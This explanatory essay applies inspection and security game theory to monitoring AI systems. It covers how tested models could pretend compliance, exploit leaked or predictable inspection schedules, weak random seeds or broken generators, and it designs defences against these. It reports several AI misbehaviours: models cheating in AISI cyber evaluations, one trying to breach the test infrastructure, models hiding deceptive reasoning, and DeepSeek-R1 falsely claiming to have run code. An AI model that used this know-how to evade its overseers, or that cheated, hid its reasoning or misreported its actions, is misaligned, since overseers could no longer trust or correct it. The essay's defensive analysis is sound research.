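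Even if the inspector knows that the inspectee has little to gain, a violation could do great harm. For example, a factory might save a small sum by skipping a filter and poison a river as a result. A bound on the ratio of gain to penalty, which was enough to deter violation A, therefore doesn't limit the harm from violation B.

To get a worst-case guarantee, the inspector needs an upper limit, H, on the harm that any violation can do. Its expected loss is then at most q + H. If it inspects every time and has at least a 50 percent chance of noticing any violation, the bound becomes 1 + H/2. Better detection reduces the expected harm in proportion to the chance that a violation is missed, but it can't guarantee a bound without H.

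Such a limit usually comes from restricting what the inspectee can do. A bank can cap how much a clerk may transfer in a day without imagining every way the clerk might steal. Enough restrictions of this kind close the action set by design.

### Harm that looks like compliance

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of AI testing that includes an undetectable violation. In the model, a company tests its code-writing AI system on 1,000 tasks, and releases the system for 10,000 real ones only if the company sees nothing wrong in any test. On each task the system can comply, by writing secure code, or defect, by writing code with a security hole. The company thinks there is an even chance that the system is misaligned, meaning here that it would rather defect once released.

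A misaligned system that defected at random on 1 percent of tasks would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, so a pass would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. A system that reasons about the tests would defect less often. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, and values doing compliant work no more than it values never being released, its best defection rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten security holes after release.

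Kovařík and colleagues then add a third action, "pretend", which means doing whatever best serves the misaligned system's aims with no risk of detection. The company can't tell pretending from complying. A misaligned system gains less from pretending than from defecting but more than from complying, so it never complies.

Kovařík and colleagues don't give a numerical example for this version, but their formula for the best defection rate still applies if the payoff from pretending replaces the payoff from complying. If defecting is worth 1 per task and pretending is worth more than 1/1,001, the best defection rate is zero. The system pretends in every test, passes, and pretends on all 10,000 real tasks. An aligned system would have passed too, so the company learns nothing and the probability of misalignment is still 50%. Adding tests only makes open defection less attractive compared with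 pretending. They warn against concluding from the simpler model that a large enough set of tests can make the harm as small as one likes.

The result depends on the system being able to pretend with no risk of exposure. If each test had even a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the pretence, independently of the others, 1,000 tests would have a 63 percent chance of exposing it. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an evaluator who overlooks a trick once will probably overlook it again.

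A system can end up pretending without planning anything. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object, and the training produced a hand that only appeared to grasp it.

### Games in which a player lacks an action

Standard game theory can deal with players who don't know each other's payoffs, but it assumes that they know every possible move. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, drop this assumption by describing several games at once. One is the actual game, which contains every move. The others are the games the players think they are playing, which may lack some moves.

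In their opening example, the first player can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or let the second player move. The second player then chooses between an outcome worth 2 to the first player and 3 to itself, and one worth 0 to the first player and 2 to itself. A first player who knows both options lets the second player move and gets 2, but one who has never thought of the better outcome stops, and both players get 1.

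Each player needs a strategy for every game that it might believe it is playing. Halpern and Rêgo call a set of these strategies a generalized Nash equilibrium if each one is a best response within its own game, and they prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists. In the running example with an undetectable B, the inspector's game contains only compliance and A, so the inspector announces a rate of 10 percent and expects compliance. The inspectee's game also contains B, which the inspectee uses every time. An observer who knows about B can predict this outcome, but the inspector can't because B isn't in its game.

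A player can also end up worse off by misjudging which moves the other side knows about. Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob both know the whole game, and its only equilibrium gives each of them a payoff of 2. But Alice wrongly believes that Bob has overlooked one of her moves, so she tries to surprise him with it. Bob anticipates this and responds in a way that leaves her with 0 and him with 1. An inspector who relies on a secret test runs a similar risk if the inspectee has worked out that the test exists.

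### Discovering the missing action

Players may discover a missing action by playing the game. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, studies this using a framework he developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier. The framework consists of a family of game trees, some with fewer actions than others. A player may be at a point in the full tree while seeing only one of the smaller trees.

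In Schipper's first example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it. She thinks the worker has two options, and delegating is better for her whichever one the worker chooses. But the worker has a third option she hasn't thought of, which gives the worker a payoff of 10 and the employer 0. She delegates, the worker takes the third option, and she does the job herself next time. Schipper argues that the first round can't count as an equilibrium, because playing it shows the employer that her view of the game was wrong.

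He proves that in a finite game this process always reaches a point where nobody discovers anything more. The players may still be unaware of some actions then, if nobody has a reason to make the move that would reveal them. The running example can settle into such a state, with the inspector checking 10 percent of occasions, never finding a violation and seeing no reason to change.

The inspector can learn about B if it notices the harm B causes. Schipper assumes that all players know their own payoffs when a round ends, but he concedes that this may be unrealistic, since Röntgen discovered X-rays without immediately realizing that the radiation was harmful. If the inspector notices the damage immediately, it suffers it once and adds B to its list, but if it notices years later or blames something else, it keeps suffering the damage in the meantime. If B is disastrous, learning about it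 from the first occurrence is too late.

### Planning for "something else"

An inspector may suspect that its list of possible violations is incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a "virtual move", a placeholder for whatever the other player might do. The player who suspects such a move adds its own estimate of what would follow, much as a chess program scores a position after looking some moves ahead. The estimate can be wrong, and the move may not exist. Schipper also outlines a version with imaginary actions, but doesn't offer a theory of how players should value them.

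The inspector can add a "something else" row to its table, but it has to guess every number in that row. If it guesses a gain of 0.2 and a 22 percent chance of noticing the violation when it inspects, its current inspection rate of 10 percent is enough to deter the violation. If it guesses a 5 percent chance instead, it needs to inspect 43 percent of occasions. If it guesses zero, no inspection rate is enough. The inspector can calculate the equilibrium for any of these guesses, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one of them.

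Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country may be more willing to make peace if it thinks its enemy has an unknown weapon, and that a player may delay a decision in the hope of learning about more moves. These are sensible precautions, but an inspector can't use them to work out how often to inspect. Economists have made more progress with contracts that still work when the agent can take actions the contract's designer doesn't know about. These contracts rely on how the agent is paid.

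### Violations that change after each detection

Once the inspector discovers B and starts checking for it, the inspectee may come up with C. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm in this situation. The regulator commits to a detection technology. If it detects and penalizes the firm's harmful conduct, the firm can pay to redesign the conduct, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. Because penalties are capped, there are three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognizes it, or keeps redesigning.

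A simpler calculation than theirs shows how these three outcomes can arise. Suppose the firm earns 1 a month from the harmful conduct, and the regulator takes T months to recognize each version. The penalty is 3 and a redesign costs 2. The first version earns the firm T − 3, so it complies if T is less than three months. Every later version also requires a redesign and earns T − 5, so the firm keeps redesigning forever if T is more than five months. If T is between three and five months, the firm does harm once and then stops.

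If the regulator buys AI tools that cut T from twelve months to six, the firm makes less money but still finds redesigning worthwhile, so the harm continues all year. The regulator also has two cases a year instead of one. The harm starts to fall only when T drops below five months.

Jin and colleagues find a threshold of this kind in their model. Below it, more intensive monitoring can increase the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply. In the simple calculation, cutting the cost of a redesign from 2 to 0.5 means the regulator has to recognize each version within three and a half months instead of five. Jin and colleagues also point out that if there aren't enough human reviewers to check what the AI tools flag, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection.

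*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the idea to firms that use algorithms to keep prices high. Each redesign changes the technical form of the conduct but leaves prices high. The article finds the same cycle of enforcement and evasion in phishing, robocalls and investment scams.

AI training can have a similar effect. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI penalized a model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs while keeping the behavior. The redesign came from the developer's own training process, so the inspectee didn't have to spend resources on it.

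### Weakening the evidence

An inspectee can also leave the violation as it is and make the evidence harder to judge. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds. The simulation is loosely based on the EU's rules for large online platforms. The auditor checks some rounds and flags a report if it differs from the true figure by more than a margin for sampling error.

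When the company bases its report on 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3 percentage points, and the auditor soon catches an overstatement of 5 points. When the company uses only 100 cases, the margin grows to more than 9 points, and the same overstatement falls within it. Burnat and Davidson tried three fixed audit schedules, and none of them caught a company that used fewer cases in this way. They also prove that auditing every round wouldn't stop it. Another policy, which audited more often after a suspicious gap, checked eight of the 12 rounds and still never flagged the company.

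A rule against reports based on fewer than 500 cases caught the trick at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had few cases. The researchers could write the rule because they already knew the trick, so its success is little evidence of how an auditor would fare against a trick nobody had thought of.

In another set of simulations, the company knew which rounds the auditor would check. It reported honestly in those rounds, overstated in all the others, and escaped detection under every audit policy. When Burnat and Davidson kept a random schedule secret, the auditor caught both simple strategies they tried instead.

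The simulated companies follow fixed strategies and have no payoffs, so the benchmark can show which tricks beat which audits but not which tricks a real company would choose.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspection had an equivalent of violation B. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty under a standard agreement from the early 1970s, which covered all nuclear material in a state. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that, in practice, the agreement essentially confined inspectors to particular points in facilities the state had declared and gave them little information about anything else.

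Iraq had such an agreement and still hid a nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work went on in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting.

The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council demanded inspections of Iraq's nuclear capabilities, including at sites Iraq hadn't declared. The IAEA describes what followed in *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Iraq first said it had nothing to declare, then listed some materials and facilities nine days later. During the second round of inspections, in June and early July, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and removed material from them. Photographs supported the suspicion that this material was related to uranium enrichment.

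The inspectors concluded that Iraq had been pursuing enrichment by electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnetic fields to separate the lighter uranium atoms needed for a bomb from the heavier ones. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a substantial secret programme that had explored four methods of enrichment. Eleven days later, the IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its agreement.

Even inspectors who suspected secret enrichment initially expected a different method. According to an IAEA account, one of their first objectives was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. Iraq did have one, and inspectors later found a large site for making centrifuges, but Iraq said it had put more work into the electromagnetic method.

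Inspectors had looked in the wrong places, but they had also missed violations at sites they did inspect. In August the IAEA reported that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium inside facilities under safeguards.

In the running example's terms, taking material from declared stocks was violation A. Rosenthal and colleagues consider the old system effective at deterring it. Undeclared enrichment was violation B, which inspections had almost no chance of detecting. This looks like displacement, but it's unclear whether Iraq would have taken declared material if inspections had been weaker.

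### Widening the search

More frequent visits to the same points wouldn't have fixed this. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the main weaknesses were in the safeguards system itself, although the IAEA also had to improve how it applied it. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can accept. The protocol gives inspectors access to every building on the site of a nuclear facility, and much more information about a state's nuclear activities and plans. If any of that information looks inconsistent, they can ask for access to other places in the country.

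The protocol also allows environmental sampling away from nuclear facilities. Inspectors collect dust, soil or water and test it for traces of nuclear work. This is a form of catch-all detection, because enriched uranium in a place that shouldn't have any is suspicious no matter how the state enriched it.

According to an IAEA overview, when a state fully applies both agreements, the agency can draw conclusions about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, as well as about whether declared material is still in peaceful use.

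The protocol still has gaps. States don't have to report equipment that has both nuclear and ordinary uses, and no one systematically verifies their export reports. But inspectors know that any route to a bomb needs nuclear material, which is difficult to handle without leaving traces. It's not clear that the violations open to an AI system share any similar requirement.

### AI systems that take unplanned routes

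Evaluators of AI systems already encounter violations they didn't plan for. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on cybersecurity tests in which AI models have to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. Breaking into the system is part of the task, but AISI counts it as cheating when a model violates a test's rules or goes outside its defined scope.

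Every model AISI tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time, without being prompted to. The models used various shortcuts, sometimes more than one in an attempt. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning.

In one test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept going and eventually tried to get into the infrastructure AISI was using to run the test, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

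More capable models didn't attempt to cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. It worries that more capable models may find ways of cheating that nobody has foreseen, or put more effort into hiding them. The harm could then grow even if the rate stayed the same.

AISI's defence is catch-all detection. An automated monitor reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions, and people review the records behind any results AISI publishes. AISI estimated how much the monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. That estimate may not hold for kinds of cheating that nobody has recognized yet, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results.

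## Can the inspectee predict when it will be inspected?

An inspectee that knows when it won't be inspected doesn't need an unlisted violation, because it can commit violation A, which an inspection always catches, only at those times.

The inspector can still publish its rate, as long as it keeps the draw secret. If it plans a year of inspections in advance and the inspectee obtains the list, the inspections never find anything, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1 per occasion, the same as if the inspectee violated every time.

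Most leaks are less complete than this. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, note that models of guards and attackers usually assume the attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy but nothing about which assignment of guards was drawn from it. A real attacker may watch a target while approaching it, or have help from an insider. An AI system might find part of the inspection schedule in a file it can read, or notice that its environment runs more slowly when a monitor is on.

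### A forecast that is right most of the time

Suppose the inspectee gets a signal about whether it faces an inspection, and that the signal is right with probability a whether or not an inspection is coming. The signal is worthless at an accuracy of a = 0.5 and always right at a = 1.

The inspectee can get an "all clear" in two ways. Either the inspector is staying away and the signal is right, which has probability (1 − q)a, or the inspector is coming and the signal is wrong, which has probability q(1 − a). Violating after an all clear gains g in the first case and costs L in the second. Complying is therefore at least as good when

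q(1 − a)L ≥ (1 − q)ag.

Collecting the terms in q gives

q ≥ ag/(ag + (1 − a)L).

When a = 0.5, the threshold is g/(g + L), as before. As a approaches 1, the second term in the denominator goes to zero, so the threshold approaches 100 percent.

| Signal accuracy | Inspection rate needed if the penalty is 9 times the gain | Penalty needed at a 10% inspection rate, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
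| 0.5 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 13.5 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 27 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 81 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 891 |
| 1 | 100% | no penalty is enough |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. The condition is the same as

q/(1 − q) ≥ (g/L) × a/(1 − a),

so a signal that is right nine times out of ten multiplies the required odds of inspection by nine, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1. A signal that is right 99 times out of 100 multiplies them by 99.

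An inspection rate just above the old threshold gives almost no protection against an inspectee that can predict inspections. A rate of 10.1 percent secures full compliance from an uninformed inspectee, but a signal that is right 50.3 percent of the time is enough to make violating worthwhile. The required rate is higher still when inspections miss violations. If an inspection catches a violation only half the time, a signal that is right 90 percent of the time raises the required rate from 20 percent to 69 percent.

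The inspection records also become misleading. With an inspection rate of 10 percent and a signal accuracy of 0.9, the inspectee gets an all clear on 82 percent of occasions and violates each time. The inspector's expected loss is 0.1 + 0.81 × 20 = 16.3. But only one inspection in ten finds a violation, because the signal gives a false all clear in only one inspection in ten. An inspector who treated its inspections as a fair sample would conclude that the inspectee violates 10 percent of the time, rather than 82 percent.

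The inspectee's average accuracy in predicting inspections can hide a dangerous leak. Suppose it normally knows nothing about when it will be inspected, but on 1% of the occasions the inspector skips, it learns for certain that there will be no inspection. Averaged over all occasions, this information is nearly worthless. The inspectee can still violate whenever it gets such a tip, and no penalty will deter it. In the running example, this adds only 0.18 per occasion to the inspector's loss. But if a single violation could do enormous harm, the inspectee only has to wait for one tip, which takes a little over 100 occasions on average.

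### A leak at one site gives away the others

When an inspector divides its resources among several sites, an inspectee that learns about inspections at one site also learns about the others. For example, if it sees the inspectors at one plant, it knows they have less time for another.

Xu and colleagues use a small example to show how much this can hurt the defender. A defender has two guards for four targets, and an attacker picks one target. If the attacker picks target 1 or 2, the defender gets 1 when a guard is there and −2 when there isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0 whichever target it picks.

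The defender can produce the same four probabilities by combining the guards in different ways. The choice of combination starts to matter when the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard.

| Defender's plan | Expected payoff without a leak | Expected payoff if target 1 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together (probability 2/3) or 3 and 4 together (1/3) | 0 | −4/3 |
| Same chance for each target, spread over all six pairs | 0 | −8/9 |
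| Always guard 1; add 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Under the first plan, the attacker can always find an unguarded target by looking at target 1. If target 1 is guarded, targets 3 and 4 are open, and if not, target 1 itself is open. Spreading the guards over all six pairs makes target 1 less informative about the others, which recovers some of the loss. The last plan, which Xu and colleagues say is optimal, always puts a guard on target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there.

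That protection leaves the defender 1/3 worse off when no leak occurs. Always guarding target 1 is better than the plan that spreads the guards over all pairs if the chance of a leak is above 3/8.

Anyone can check these figures by hand with four targets, but the calculation gets much harder in large games. Without leaks, the defender needs to find only one probability per target, which a standard method does quickly. With leaks, it also needs to know how often each pair of targets is guarded at the same time. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in finding the best plan is then NP-hard, even in the simplest kind of security game. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem is manageable if only a few targets can leak, because the work grows rapidly with the number of leaking targets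 but only moderately with the total. Finding out which targets can leak therefore helps an inspector compute its plan, as well as fix the leaks.

### How much randomness a schedule needs

Even an inspectee with no spies and no access to the schedule may be able to predict future inspections from past ones, depending on how much real randomness went into choosing them.

Matching pennies is the simplest game for studying whether the inspectee can predict inspections. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin in every round, so each makes n tosses in a game of n rounds.

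Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, study a player that must make n choices using only n(1 − γ) coin tosses, where γ is the share of the needed tosses it lacks. The player then has at most 2^(n(1−γ)) possible ways to play. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list them all, cross out those that don't fit the choices so far, and bet each round on the choice that most of the remaining ones predict. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining list. They prove that the opponent's expected winnings and the information it gains, measured in bits, add up to at least 1 per round. Because the opponent can gain at most n(1 − γ) bits in total, its expected winnings are at least nγ, or γ per round. For example, a player with half the tosses it needs loses at least half a point per round on average.

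Two such players can therefore reach a γ-approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than γ per round by changing its strategy, if and only if both have n(1 − γ) tosses. With 900 tosses each for 1,000 rounds, the smallest γ they can reach is 0.1.

The same attack works on an inspection schedule. Suppose a computer program turns a four-digit number into a schedule for 1,000 occasions, with a 10 percent chance of inspection on each. There are only 10,000 possible schedules. An inspectee that has the program can generate all of them and compare them with the inspections it has seen. After about 50 occasions it will usually have ruled out all but one, and it then knows which of the other 950 will be inspected. The inspection rate is still 10 percent, and the schedule would pass an ordinary statistical test for randomness.

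*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extends the result beyond matching pennies. In every repeated two-player zero-sum game that requires randomness, the amount needed for an equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The same is true of other games that require randomness if no equilibrium gives any player more than it could secure alone. The running example is one of these games when both sides move at once, because the inspector could also get its equilibrium payoff of −1 by always inspecting, and the inspectee could get its equilibrium payoff of 0 by always complying.

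Some games need only a fixed amount of randomness, however many rounds there are. In these games, each player has some equilibrium that gives it more than it could guarantee itself, and the threat of losing that extra payoff can replace the coin tosses. This doesn't work when the interests of the inspector and the inspectee conflict as sharply as in the running example.

### Short seeds and limited opponents

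The opponent can search the whole list of possible schedules if the inspector starts from a four-digit number. If the inspector starts from 256 random bits instead, the list has about 10^77 entries, and no computer could go through it.

This is the idea behind a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players can run only efficient algorithms, n^δ coin tosses are enough to get very close to equilibrium in a game of n rounds, for any δ above zero and large enough n. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take about 1,000 tosses.

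Such equilibria exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hubáček and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography. They also prove that if these functions don't exist, an efficient opponent in any repeated two-player zero-sum game can profit from any player who uses too little randomness. The opponent uses the player's past choices to reconstruct the player's hidden randomness until the next choice is almost certain, then plays the best response. They prove only that the profit isn't negligible, and leave open how large it could be.

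The inspectee's computing power matters too. Budinich and Fortnow describe an arrangement, under stronger assumptions, in which one player needs even fewer tosses, a number proportional to the logarithm of n. But that player must be able to run longer computations than its opponent. If an inspector faces a more capable AI system with plenty of hardware, the AI system may be the one that can run longer computations.

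A short seed therefore protects an inspector only against an inspectee that can't break the generator. This limitation is a more serious concern when the inspectee is good at mathematics than when it is a human smuggler or a polluting factory.

### AI and cryptography in 2026

Software commonly builds pseudorandom generators from ciphers or hash functions, so attacks on these are the ones an inspector should worry about. AI systems made real progress on such attacks in 2026, though mostly against weakened versions of the ciphers and hash functions.

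Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found with little human help. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38. This seriously weakened HAWK, but an inspector wouldn't use a signature scheme of this kind to draw an inspection schedule.

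The other attack is more relevant because it targets AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which is often used in random number generators. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the model sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical even against seven rounds, because it needs the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't work against all ten. Anthropic also reports improving attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash function SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten.

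A wider test had similar results. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models tried the 191 code-breaking tasks in CryptanalysisBench. They broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes in the easier tier, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one.

A possibly more serious case emerged in December 2026, when Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Three US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, a senior British official called the discovery new and valid, and said it was separate from Anthropic's newly published theoretical attack on newer encryption standards (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

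The governments haven't named the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says the people who know are sworn to secrecy and the public has only "breadcrumbs" to work from. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the weak point is probably a family of 256-bit elliptic curves, based on the wording of the official advice. Nobody in a position to know has confirmed this. If it is right, the discovery concerns the systems that computers use to agree on keys and sign messages, which are different from the ciphers and hash functions inside most generators.

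None of this shows that an AI system can predict the output of a well-made generator, but it does give inspectors less reason for confidence. People trust AES because experts have tried to break it for 25 years and failed. That record is weaker evidence of security against an inspectee that may soon be better at breaking ciphers than the experts are. Anthropic notes that within a year language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that human reviewers had missed. An inspectee that learned to predict the draws would also have good reason to hide it.

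A prediction of an inspection is useful only before the inspection happens, so the inspector only needs a random number generator that the inspectee can't break in time. The inspector can also change the seed often. People who use cryptography to keep secrets often need protection that lasts longer, because a spy can store an encrypted message today and read it in ten years if someone has broken the cipher by then.

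### Language models as inspectors

Developers increasingly use language models to monitor other AI systems, and they might naturally let the model decide when to inspect. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether language models can act at random when they need to. The study used six models, none of them its developer's largest: three with publicly available weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

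In one task, Foster told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, and repeated the request in fresh conversations. Foster tested nine probabilities, including 10 percent, the inspection rate in the running example. In a second task, the models played a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, and Foster calculated how much more than its equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn by learning a model's habits. Each model did both tasks with and without a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The results below are for models that reasoned before answering.

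| Model | Chose the "10 percent" letter, no tool | With tool | Opponent's extra earnings in the game, no tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 10.0% | 26% | none (−1.5%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 11.7% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 7.5% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 10.2% | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 9.0% | 22% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2.1% | 10.6% | 56% | 14% |

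Without the tool, five of the six models never chose the less likely letter when its probability was 10 percent. If these models decided when to inspect in the same way, telling them to inspect 10 percent of the time would lead to no inspections. Reasoning made this worse. Qwen3.8 picked the less likely letter fairly often when it had to answer at once, but never when it could think first. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more varied, didn't bring any of the three open models to the right probabilities.

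With the tool, all six matched the stated probabilities about as closely as a perfect randomizer would have in the same number of trials. The average error across all nine probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3.

Older models had the same weakness. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play hide-and-seek against a seeker that could see the model's probabilities and looked in the most likely place. A perfectly random hider would escape about 85 percent of the time. The largest model they tested escaped 75.5 percent of the time before it was trained to be an assistant, while Meta's own assistant version of it escaped only 31 percent of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better. Assistant training seems to push models towards a single best answer, which would make an inspector easier to predict.

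### Right on average and still predictable

An inspector model that sees its past decisions can match a target inspection rate without choosing randomly. When Foster showed the models their previous choices and asked for an even split, five of the six came close to 50 percent, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. An inspectee that saw the last decision could predict the next one with the same accuracy by guessing the opposite. By the formula above, in the running example, even a 50 percent inspection rate is too low to deter an inspectee whose accuracy exceeds 0.9, although it is five times the rate needed against an uninformed inspectee.

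Two models also filled quotas. Asked to choose a letter with probability 1/3 over ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs, whereas independent draws would have done so in about 12. Quotas can increase the inspector's loss by making inspections predictable. Suppose an inspector makes exactly one inspection in every ten occasions, at a random moment, and the inspectee can see when it happens. The inspectee complies until the inspection is over, then violates on the remaining occasions, an average of 4.5. The inspector's loss is (1 + 4.5 × 20)/10 = 9.1 per occasion, against 0.1 for independent draws at the same rate.

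Foster's models also favored actions that carried larger prizes for themselves. In equilibrium, a player's own prizes shouldn't affect how it mixes its actions, just as the cost of an inspection doesn't affect the inspector's rate in the basic game. But when one action carried a prize eight times the base amount, the models chose it at least 95 percent of the time, where equilibrium required 50 percent. Many had calculated the equilibrium correctly, then looked for a reason to pick one action. In one of the 68 replies Foster read closely, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, "But since I have to pick one", and chose the action with the big prize.

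The tool didn't always help, because using it was optional. Haiku drew a number for nearly every decision, while Gemma 4 drew one in only 7 percent of the games where the prizes were unequal enough to sway its choices. An opponent could still earn 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but any remaining gain against Haiku and Luna was too small to distinguish from zero.

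### When the inspectee is a copy of the inspector

A company may well use the same model, or closely related models, as both inspector and inspectee. The inspectee can then try to predict inspections by working out what it would do in the inspector's place.

Foster measured how often two runs of a model made the same choice given the same prompt. Without the tool, two runs of Haiku playing the first role in the game agreed 90 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the prizes. If an inspectee could predict its inspector with 97 percent accuracy, the deterrence threshold in the running example would rise to 78 percent. With the tool, the Haiku runs agreed about half the time, as two fair coins would. Two runs of Gemma 4, which mostly ignored the tool, still agreed 93 to 98 percent of the time when the prizes were unequal.

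These figures are for identical prompts, but a real inspectee might not know the inspector's instructions. In Foster's experiments, even the order of the options sometimes changed a model's choice, and Foster leaves open whether such habits carry over from one setting to another. But an inspectee could learn the inspector's habits by watching it, and what it learned from one inspector would help it predict every other copy.

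The model should not generate the random number itself. Foster recommends prescribing the probabilities and supplying the randomizer wherever the right mix is known. An inspector can also have ordinary software draw the number, compare it with q and start the inspection, leaving the model to examine the results. The software should also keep the log, because a model's own account of how it made a random choice is poor evidence that the choice was random. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that when asked for a random number, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a line of code to generate one and claimed to have run it, although it had no means of running code.

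Ordinary software can fail as well. To make the experiment repeatable, Foster generated the tool's numbers from fixed master seeds, such as 2026101701 for Haiku, which looks like a date followed by a two-digit number. Using fixed seeds is good scientific practice, and the models never saw them. But an inspector who chose seeds this way would risk making inspections predictable. A year of dates with 100 numbers for each gives 36,500 possible seeds, and an inspectee with a copy of the program could search them in seconds.

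### Physical randomness

If the inspectee might break the inspector's pseudorandom generator, the most direct remedy is to replace it with a physical source of randomness. Electronic noise and radioactive decay can supply fresh random bits for every draw, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on one-way functions or on limits to the inspectee's mathematical ability. A draw with a 10 percent chance of inspection takes about 0.47 bits on average, so a schedule for a million occasions fits in less than 60 kilobytes.

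The inspector has to trust the device. Someone who replaced the noise source with a good pseudorandom generator and kept the seed could predict the output, which would still pass the same statistical tests. A partial remedy is to combine several independent sources, for instance by adding their bits and recording 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one source is sound and nobody can adjust the others after seeing it.

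Physical randomness also protects the draw only until someone writes it down. Anyone who steals a list of next month's inspections can predict them, even if the list was generated from radioactive decay. An AI system may be able to reach the computer that holds the list. One of the models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get into the infrastructure running the test. The inspector can leave less time for a leak by drawing each inspection at the last moment, but inspectors who have to travel, or monitors that take time to start, will always give some warning.

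### Drawing after the inspectee has acted

The inspector can remove that warning altogether by recording everything and deciding afterwards what to review. Tax authorities work like this, since taxpayers file their returns before anyone chooses which to audit. If the inspector records 1,000 actions and then picks 100 at random, each violation has a 10 percent chance of review. Even an inspectee that spies on the inspector can't find out which actions will be reviewed before it acts, because the inspector hasn't picked them yet.

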